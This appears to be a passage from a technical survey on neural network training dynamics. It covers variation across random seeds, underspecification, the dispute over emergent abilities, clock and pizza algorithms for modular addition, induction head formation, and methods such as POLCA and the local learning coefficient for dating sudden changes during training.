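Most of these transformers have only one or two layers, and the researchers designed their tasks so that the best strategies would have exact formulas. Even in these simple settings, two predictors are not always enough to describe the network, as the Markov chains show. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network, and they tested their equation only on sequences from training tasks. They think it could be extended to four strategies, but have not done so.

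Natural text has no known list of tasks or distribution they came from, so nobody can write down $M$ or $G$ for it or calculate a language model's relative distance from them. Training on text may also favour combining stored knowledge with context over choosing between them. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) suggests that language models store statistics about short sequences of words, because there are too many long ones, and use the context to set the weight of each earlier word. *Contrast Matters* adds that examples in real language tasks resemble the question to varying degrees, whereas in many artificial tasks they either match it or do not. A test on a language model would therefore need inputs on which the strategies give different answers, like the swapped labels in the character experiment.

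## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

To find out how much of a network's behaviour is due to chance, researchers train it repeatedly with the same data, architecture and training objective but different random seeds, then compare the resulting networks. These networks usually have nearly the same average loss, but their outputs can still differ completely on inputs where the training data don't determine what the output should be.

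### What a change of seed isolates

If 60 of 100 runs learn a skill and 40 do not, the objective, the data and the size of the network cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in every run. If all 100 runs learn the skill, the objective could be the reason, but so could the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

Repeating a training run with many seeds takes a lot of computing time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each of 14 sizes. One run took up to six hours on a graphics processor, so the whole set took up to 17,000 hours, or nearly two years on a single processor. A laboratory that needs a data centre for weeks to train one large model can't repeat the run 200 times.

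Researchers who want to study larger models therefore take shortcuts. They fine-tune one pretrained model many times, or randomise a small part of it and continue training. These runs show how chance can affect the later part of training. But if the resulting models behave alike, that may be because they started with most of the same weights.

Two runs with the same true error rate can also differ by chance in their scores on a limited test set, because they make mistakes on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated this effect from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, 1,000 times each on one task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, compared with an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24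 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from the limited test set, while most of the larger model's came from real differences in quality between runs.

### Equal scores, different rules

In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the model varied. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They also largely agreed on individual examples. Of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

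The researchers then used a test designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have given 50%. The networks were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. Nobody could have predicted from the ordinary scores which networks relied on the shortcut.

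McCoy and his co-authors suggest that the loss has many low points that gradient descent is equally likely to reach. Later work on the same 100 networks, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It found that the networks that used the shortcut and those that handled word order better lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A run that has settled in one basin is unlikely to cross into the other, because the loss would have to rise first.

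Researchers call this problem underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. More test data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, just as testing a network on sums that don't require carrying cannot show whether it has learned to carry.

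### Addition models that succeed or fail

Zhao and colleagues studied how this variation changes with network size. They trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they gave the models markers showing which digits belong together and had them write the answer from the last digit to the first. One series had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and the other had 1 to 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

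At many network sizes, accuracy on 40-digit sums was bimodal, with some runs doing well, others doing badly, and few in between. As the networks grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs, but the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size.

A gradual change in the probability of success can look sudden when researchers train only one network at each size. Suppose the probability is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average over many seeds then rises evenly. A researcher who trains one network per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the three steps. There is also a 39% chance that a larger network fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

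In Zhao and colleagues' own runs, some seeds produced very abrupt curves and others nearly straight ones. They measure abruptness by dividing the total improvement by the median step between neighbouring sizes. Accuracies of 0, 2, 4, 90 and 92% give 92/2 = 46, while an even rise from 0 to 92% in four steps gives 92/23 = 4. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the points on each curve are separate draws, and no lasting property of the seed explains the curve's shape.

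Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only in larger networks, so an experiment with one run per size can easily overestimate how large a network has to be.

They also trained networks to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. Networks with one layer counted almost perfectly over sequences of up to 30 numbers, the longest in training, but all of them failed at 60, at every width. Among networks with four layers, average accuracy at 60 first fell and then rose as width increased, while the average among successful runs rose throughout. Over the widths where average accuracy fell, wider networks were less likely to learn the general procedure, but those that did learn it applied it more accurately.

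### Whether the metric creates the jumps

These results bear on a dispute about emergent abilities in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that researchers cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence is a "mirage" created by how researchers score the answers.

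Long addition is an example of how this could happen. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 40 digits right, and its errors are independent, only 1.5% of its answers will be completely correct. At 95% per digit the figure is 13%, and at 99% it is 67%. A score that counts only perfect answers therefore jumps from 1.5% to 67% when accuracy per digit rises by nine percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain every case this way. According to Zhao and colleagues, they found that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, remained emergent.

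If the metric alone were responsible for the two groups of addition models, they should merge under a score without a threshold. Zhao and colleagues tested this by taking the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaging over all answers:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{i}\, L\big(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

This measure changes smoothly whenever the model's probabilities do, yet the two groups were still visible at the sizes where accuracy had separated them clearly. The separation was weaker in the counting task because the failing runs were more spread out. Using the worst token is arguably severe, but severity alone would not sort runs of the same size into two groups. Zhao and colleagues accept that an average over all tokens would hide many failures, because errors are rare.

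*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different argument that emergence can be real. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, so no change of metric could reveal the ability in a shallower network. This agrees with the evidence for a minimum capacity, but it does not show whether a network above the minimum will learn the task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others remain as bimodal results across seeds.

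Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right. Metrics can create apparent jumps in ability, but some networks do have a skill that others lack, as those who defend emergence say. However, they often write as if reaching a particular size were enough to gain the skill. In the addition experiments, networks needed a minimum size to learn it, and above that minimum, size affected the probability that a run succeeded. Forecasting an ability from smaller models would therefore require estimating both the probability that a run succeeds and how well the successful runs do.

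### Bimodal results in language models

Zhao and colleagues tested two language models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They randomised the last attention layer and the layer that produces the output probabilities, then trained all the weights on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They report repeating this 80 times for each mixture, although their appendix gives 20 for some results on the larger model.

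When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% that guessing gives, because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored about 25% or more. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%, and its runs split into groups only at lower proportions.

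The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). In some mixtures, the runs formed separate groups in loss that were not visible in accuracy. But the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak, so anyone who monitored only that average would have thought the runs were nearly identical.

This experiment doesn't show that two complete pretraining runs would differ as much as these groups did. None of the Qwen models started from scratch, and most of their weights were already trained. Much of the difference between the groups was in whether the damaged model relearned the narrow skill of giving a valid answer.

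Zhao and colleagues trained much smaller language models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the question examples in training fitted both rules. The models only had to copy the other training sentences, which the researchers varied and which could favour either rule.

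When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on cases that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models differed more from one another because each applied one rule more consistently. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned the other one. Larger Qwen models, by contrast, varied less between runs, so the effect of size on variation depends on the task and the range of sizes.

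### Random times of emergence in Pythia

Some small models have been pretrained in full with several seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most 1,000 training steps apart. The researchers counted an ability as present when the correct next token was the model's most probable one, and looked for the first checkpoint where this happened.

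The study covered four simple abilities: repeating a sequence of numbers, completing a word that has appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. For each ability, the probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired the ability. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to repeat the sequence. With only ten runs at each size, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

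Each test used a single piece of text, because the time of emergence also varied between examples of the same task within one run. A model that can repeat one sequence may fail on another until later in training. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to carry out a procedure separately from when to apply it. Their data therefore show when a model could handle a particular example, which is only a rough guide to when it had the general skill.

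To find out what changed at that moment, they compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. For each attention head, they recorded how strongly every token attended to each earlier token in the later checkpoint, then inserted this pattern into the earlier checkpoint without changing any weights. A head in the earlier checkpoint normally outputs $SV$, where $S$ is its own attention pattern and $V$ is the information available to it. With the inserted pattern $S'$, it outputs $S'V$.

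Inserting the attention patterns of at most 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, but one head was usually not enough. Repeating a sequence, for example, needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens, so the bottleneck was learning where to attend.

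This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the ability followed. However, they chose the heads based on their effect on the same text they used in the test. They also tested only the last step before the ability appeared, and other necessary parts may have taken just as long to form earlier in training. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities were simple.

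Baherwani and colleagues studied the bottleneck more closely with artificial data. In one task, a variant of the parity problem, the network received 16 random bits and had to compute 16 more, each from three particular bits. The network learned the output bits abruptly, and their order and timing depended on the seed. When the researchers increased every head's attention to the correct positions, the long plateau disappeared. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this intervention but converged in fewer than 1,000 with it.

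Networks with more heads did better on this task. The researchers suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads would give a network more chances to find it. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern in time, at least one would find it in 34% of networks with 8 heads, 56% of those with 16 and 81% of those with 32. Such a search would also produce the gradual rise in success rates that Zhao and colleagues observed. However, real heads are not independent, since they learn from the same error. In a second artificial task, having many very small heads also slowed learning.

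### The clock and the pizza

Different runs can also reach perfect accuracy by different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, but they used these points in two ways.

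The clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles from coordinates, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, and attention makes this possible.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line. For example, the pairs (10, 3), (0, 1) and (11, 2) all have midpoints on the line at 15°. Instead of multiplication, this method needs absolute values, which ordinary feed-forward neurons can easily compute. It fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) therefore have the same midpoint,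 although their answers are 8 and 10.

The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer $c$ reflect this weakness:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the number at which the sums wrap around (59 in Zhong and colleagues' experiments) and $k$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.97 for 10 and 11 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. In a network without normal attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network compensated for the pizza formula's weakness on opposite numbers by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on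 another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention, in varying proportions, with a version that gives every token the same weight. Networks with little normal attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with a lot mostly used the clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. They report that starting weights can also change the algorithm, but their main experiments varied attention and width as well, so they do not measure the effect of the seed alone. Only 34% of all the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6% to 12% of deeper ones. The researchers left the remaining networks' methods for later study.

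*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In a pizza network with $p = 59$, neurons with $k = 15$ respond strongly to numbers about 3.9 (59/15) apart, so they roughly indicate the remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with other spacings narrow the answer down further. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

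Both descriptions can be correct, because whether two runs have "the same" solution depends on how much detail the comparison includes. The networks combine several imprecise clues in the same way but calculate each clue differently. This difference matters in practice because a pizza network that loses some of its circles makes errors on pairs of numbers that a clock network would still add correctly.

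### What makes solutions more or less alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what controls the amount of variation. Degeneracy is their term for differences between networks that do a task equally well. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each condition, on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and keeping track of a position from a series of movements. They stopped training each network when it reached a set loss for its task, so the networks in a comparison did the task about equally well.

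The researchers compared the networks at three levels. For weights, they used the distance

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P}\,\lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P\rVert_F$$

where $P$ renumbers the neurons. Without this step, two identical networks would look different if their neurons happened to be in a different order. For activity, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next internal state from its recent ones, and compared the rules after allowing for rotations and reflections. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the error varied between networks.

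The table shows what happened when they increased each of four factors.

| Factor increased | Activity over time | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favour simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

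Harder tasks leave fewer workable patterns of activity, which would explain why the networks' activity became more alike. Their weights moved apart because a harder task forces a network to change its initial random features more, a process called feature learning. The fifty networks started with different weights, so larger changes could leave them further apart. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the strength of feature learning directly, and found that strengthening it also made the networks' activity more alike and their weights more different.

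Stronger feature learning made the networks' activity on the training task more alike, but it also made their behaviour on longer trials less predictable. The average error on these trials also rose, so the researchers suspect the networks fitted the training conditions too closely.

Wider networks normally do less feature learning, which can make their activity less alike, and Huang and colleagues saw consistent convergence as width increased only after they had compensated for this. Their measure of behaviour records only how much the errors vary, so 50 networks that all fail equally badly count as consistent. The comparisons of activity are more reliable, since the distances between networks were about ten times as large as those between two samples of activity from the same network.

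### What recurs from run to run

Separate runs are most alike in what the training data test directly. In recurrent networks, this includes some of the structure of the computation. For example, a network that has to remember whether the last signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1 needs eight stable states, one for each combination. Huang and colleagues cite *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) for the finding that trained networks may share such features, including how their stable states connect, while the geometry of their activity varies widely.

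Even when runs differ, the variety may be limited. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but these solutions fell into a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons that produced a slow rhythm remained relatively independent of the others in most runs, but other parts of the networks' structure depended on the starting weights. Retrained versions of AlexNet again separated colour from black-and-white edges, and the 20-task networks formed similar clusters in repeated runs.

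Every training run can converge on the same kind of solution because training favours it, even when the task allows others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that resembles that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without the stable states that ordinary training tends to produce, and instead kept the relevant information in constantly changing patterns of activity. Some of them also did better under difficult new conditions.

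For language models, the evidence of convergence is less direct. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which wider vision and language models developed more similar internal representations. That does not establish that the models share circuits, and in Huang and colleagues' own recurrent networks, the similarity of representations did not follow the similarity of activity over time. Baherwani and colleagues found that one of the heads that helped Pythia identify the recipient in a sentence behaved roughly like a head other researchers had found in GPT-2, which another organisation trained separately. But this is a single example, and they did not check whether the ten Pythia seeds used corresponding heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, they compared heads only between examples of the same task within each run. The most important heads for two examples overlapped by 23% on average,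 compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. A head that matters for one example may therefore not matter for another, even in the same network.

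## Studies of when abilities and components form during training

Tests on a finished network can show that one attention head matters for code and another for brackets, but not when or how the two came to differ. To find out, researchers take the same measurement on successive training checkpoints. In small models, they can also repeat the training and intervene in it.

The average loss is of little use for deciding which checkpoints to compare. In the quantization model, sudden gains are not visible in the average because each one is small and they come at different times. Improvements on some tokens can also cancel out worse predictions on others, as in the comparison of networks A and B.

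### Syntactic attention and induction heads

Some changes are large enough to show in the average loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three seeds. BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

The researchers measured two things during this drop. One was how well the attention heads picked out a word's syntactic neighbours, such as the adjective that describes a noun. The other was the score on BLiMP, a test in which the model should find the grammatical sentence in each pair more probable. Both rose abruptly, the attention first and the test score shortly afterwards. To date a sudden change in a measurement $f$, they looked for the step $t$ with the largest value of

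$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

The break is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. If a score is 50%, 51%, 65% and 70% at four evenly spaced checkpoints, the break is at the second, where the gain per interval rises from 1 percentage point to 14.

The timing does not prove that syntactic attention caused the grammatical ability, and the two did not correlate across seeds. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised attention between syntactic neighbours. Models penalised throughout training never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. The penalty may also have blocked attention that the models needed for other purposes, but the result is still much better evidence of causation than the timing alone.

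Rewarding syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training but made the model worse later. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers conclude that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appeared at around 6,000 steps in the penalised models. Switching off the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced the worst models.

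The best-known sudden change in next-token predictors is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later reaches "the" again. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, has already recorded at the position of "cat" that "the" came before it. At the second "the", the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "cat". Neither head helps with this task without the other.

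How sudden the change looks depends on the measurement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier results for a small transformer trained for 50,000 steps. The induction heads' attention to the right tokens and the model's ability to learn from context improved mostly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500. But the connection between the weights of the two kinds of head had been strengthening gradually since about step 2,000. Similarly, the carried digits in Naidu and colleagues' addition networks formed well before the loss dropped.

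### Sudden changes that the loss curve hides

Chen and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding sudden changes without knowing in advance which abilities to look for. The method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), divides the change in loss first by individual token and then by direction in the space of weights.

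Between two checkpoints, the weights move from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. For a token $x$, the resulting change in loss is approximately

$$L(x; w_{t+1}) - L(x; w_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x; w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1} - w_t\rangle$$

Each $b$ is one direction. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. Suppose the slope is −2 in one direction and the weights move 0.1 along it, while in another the slope is 1 and the weights move 0.2. The two contributions are −0.2 and +0.2, so the token's loss stays the same, although training has improved one thing that affects it and damaged another.

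The result depends on the choice of directions. Every 200 steps, the researchers considered only directions at right angles to all the earlier ones and added the one in which the average loss curved most strongly. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over training as a whole, because these mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth. They also corrected for curvature, which made little difference.

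Adding up a token's contributions along one direction gives a curve over training. The researchers grouped tokens with similar curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups. This suits the "polygenic" tokens that Michaud and colleagues could not assign to a single skill.

The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digit positions, because the model learned them at different times. It did not isolate the digits that depend on a carry from the column to the right. The table shows the highest share of carries in any one group, along with the share of groups that had a sudden change after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off.

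| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to each single weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA groups the tokens again for every direction, so it has more chances to produce one very pure group than a method that groups them once. But the result does not depend entirely on a lucky pick, because the second of the top two directions already gave a group with 90% carries. The dates of the sudden changes are less certain. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the same formula as Chen and colleagues, which, as written, finds where a falling loss levels off, not where it starts to fall. Some changes may therefore have begun before step 1,000. This would affect all four methods, so it does not explain why POLCA found so many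 more.

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose slightly for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves of these groups were smooth.

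This supports the idea that a smooth curve can hide many abrupt ones, but the evidence is weaker for text than for arithmetic. The researchers could check every arithmetic token for a carry, but they refined the text labels by hand, using the ten examples closest to the centre of each group. They also say that one direction may mix several concepts. Larger models would need a more efficient way of choosing directions, and researchers rarely save checkpoints often enough to trace such curves.

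### Measuring how much a head has learned

POLCA groups tokens, whereas the local learning coefficient can describe the parts of a network. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Nearby weight settings that raise the loss by at most $t$ occupy a certain volume. If halving $t$ divides this volume by $2^\lambda$ when $t$ is very small, the coefficient is $\lambda$.

If moving a single weight by $v$ raises the loss by $v^2$, halving the limit on the rise in loss shrinks the weight's permitted range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises by only $v^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect, $\lambda$ is 0. A higher coefficient means that fewer changes to the weights are harmless, so the weights hold more information.

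Nobody can compute these volumes for a transformer. Researchers instead make many small random changes to the trained weights $w^*$, favouring changes that keep the loss low and stay close to $w^*$, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random changes, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the procedure avoids high losses. If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the changes raise the loss by 0.02 on average, the estimate is 20.

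In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined this measure in two ways. They changed the weights of only one head, which gives a coefficient for that head. They also measured the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code, which indicates how much the weights have learned about that kind of text.

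They studied the small transformer with 50,000 training steps mentioned above. It has 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no feed-forward neurons. Hoogland and colleagues had already divided its training into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, up to about step 900. It then learned "multigrams", common combinations of three or more tokens that may have other tokens between them. Previous-token heads developed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, which ran from about step 8,500 to step 17,500. In the last stage, the model converged.

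At first, the heads' coefficients followed similar curves. The curves later separated, and grouping them automatically by shape matched the types that the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour. The researchers had identified two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more combinations had higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets.

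Some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, the heads that later became induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams, so anyone who tested them then would have classified them differently.

The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients at the end of training. But when the researchers measured the loss on code, one head's coefficient was clearly higher, so they predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and examined the tokens whose loss rose most. As predicted, the examples for the head with the higher coefficient on code contained more punctuation and special characters. This check used selected examples, and both heads still copy repeated sequences, so they differ only in emphasis.

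Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator has limits. Its theory assumes that the weights are at a low point of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. No one knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. The coefficient also describes how heads diverge without explaining why, a question Sagitova and colleagues address with their solvable model.

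### What holds across four seeds

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extended the method from types of text to single tokens. They asked how a head's coefficient would respond if a particular token became slightly more common after a particular context. They call this response a susceptibility. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ after context $x$, it is

$$\chi_{xy}^C = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

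where $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss caused by changing that head alone, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. The susceptibility is negative if changes that damage the head's overall performance also make this token less probable, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token.

Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Baker and colleagues looked for the main patterns in these numbers. The strongest was the same for all heads and concerned where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction heads and the heads that support them from all the others. The same separation appeared with all four random seeds used for training.

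In 2025, Wang and colleagues tracked the susceptibilities through training and plotted them as maps in which tokens with similar values lie close together. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the rest while the induction heads were forming. The maps also showed an unexpected group of space tokens, arranged by how many spaces came before them. The model apparently learns to count spaces, although the researchers do not know how.

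The four seeds produced similar maps that developed similarly, even though different heads performed functions such as induction in each run. This agrees with experiments on branches in vision networks, where the data determined which functions existed and chance determined which branch performed each one. The similarity of the maps is partly a visual judgement, and the importance of spaces may depend on how this model's vocabulary splits text. Four runs of one tiny architecture cannot show that larger models develop in the same way.

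Some evidence comes from larger models, though it does not cover their training. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 groups with recognisable themes, such as exponents in formulas or the dots in abbreviations. The groups stayed coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Half matched features found in Pythia-70M by a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into many rarely active features. The other half could be real patterns that the autoencoder missed or groups that play little part in how the model works.

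### Features that help only with later tokens

Training on next-token prediction produces previous-token heads, even though the information they record may not help predict the very next token. At the position of "cat", for example, such a head may record that "the" came before it, which becomes useful only if "the" appears again. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked which part of the gradient creates such features.

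They divide the gradient according to how it reaches the weights. For a feature at position $i$, the direct signal comes from the loss on the next token. The pre-cached signal comes from the losses at later positions, where attention heads can attend back to position $i$. The shared signal reaches the weights without passing through the feature at position $i$. It exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others.

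To separate the signals, the researchers compute each loss twice, once normally and once with a block that prevents gradients from flowing back through the feature's position and layer. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\bar L_j$ is the same loss with the block, the full gradient is

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla(L_i - \bar L_i)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla(L_j - \bar L_j)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla \bar L_j}_{\text{shared}}$$

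The three parts add up exactly because the blocked terms cancel. After training a model, the researchers train it again with the same seed and data order. At every step, they calculate how much each part moves the feature towards its final form, and they add up these amounts over the whole run.

Researchers can also remove a signal. They remove pre-caching by stopping gradients from flowing through attention to earlier positions, and they remove sharing by using separate weights for early and late positions. In one test, a sequence began with random tokens and continued with whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the random part. Solving this takes one layer to record the previous token and another to use that record, much like an induction circuit. Models without pre-caching could not learn the task. Models without either signal had the weakest record of the previous token in the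 random part, where it does not help predict the next token.

Rofin and colleagues next trained a transformer to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The model's internal activity contained information about the board. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, while others do not matter until later. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each signal's influence on how well the model represents the two kinds of square. Positive numbers mean the signal helped.

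| Signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

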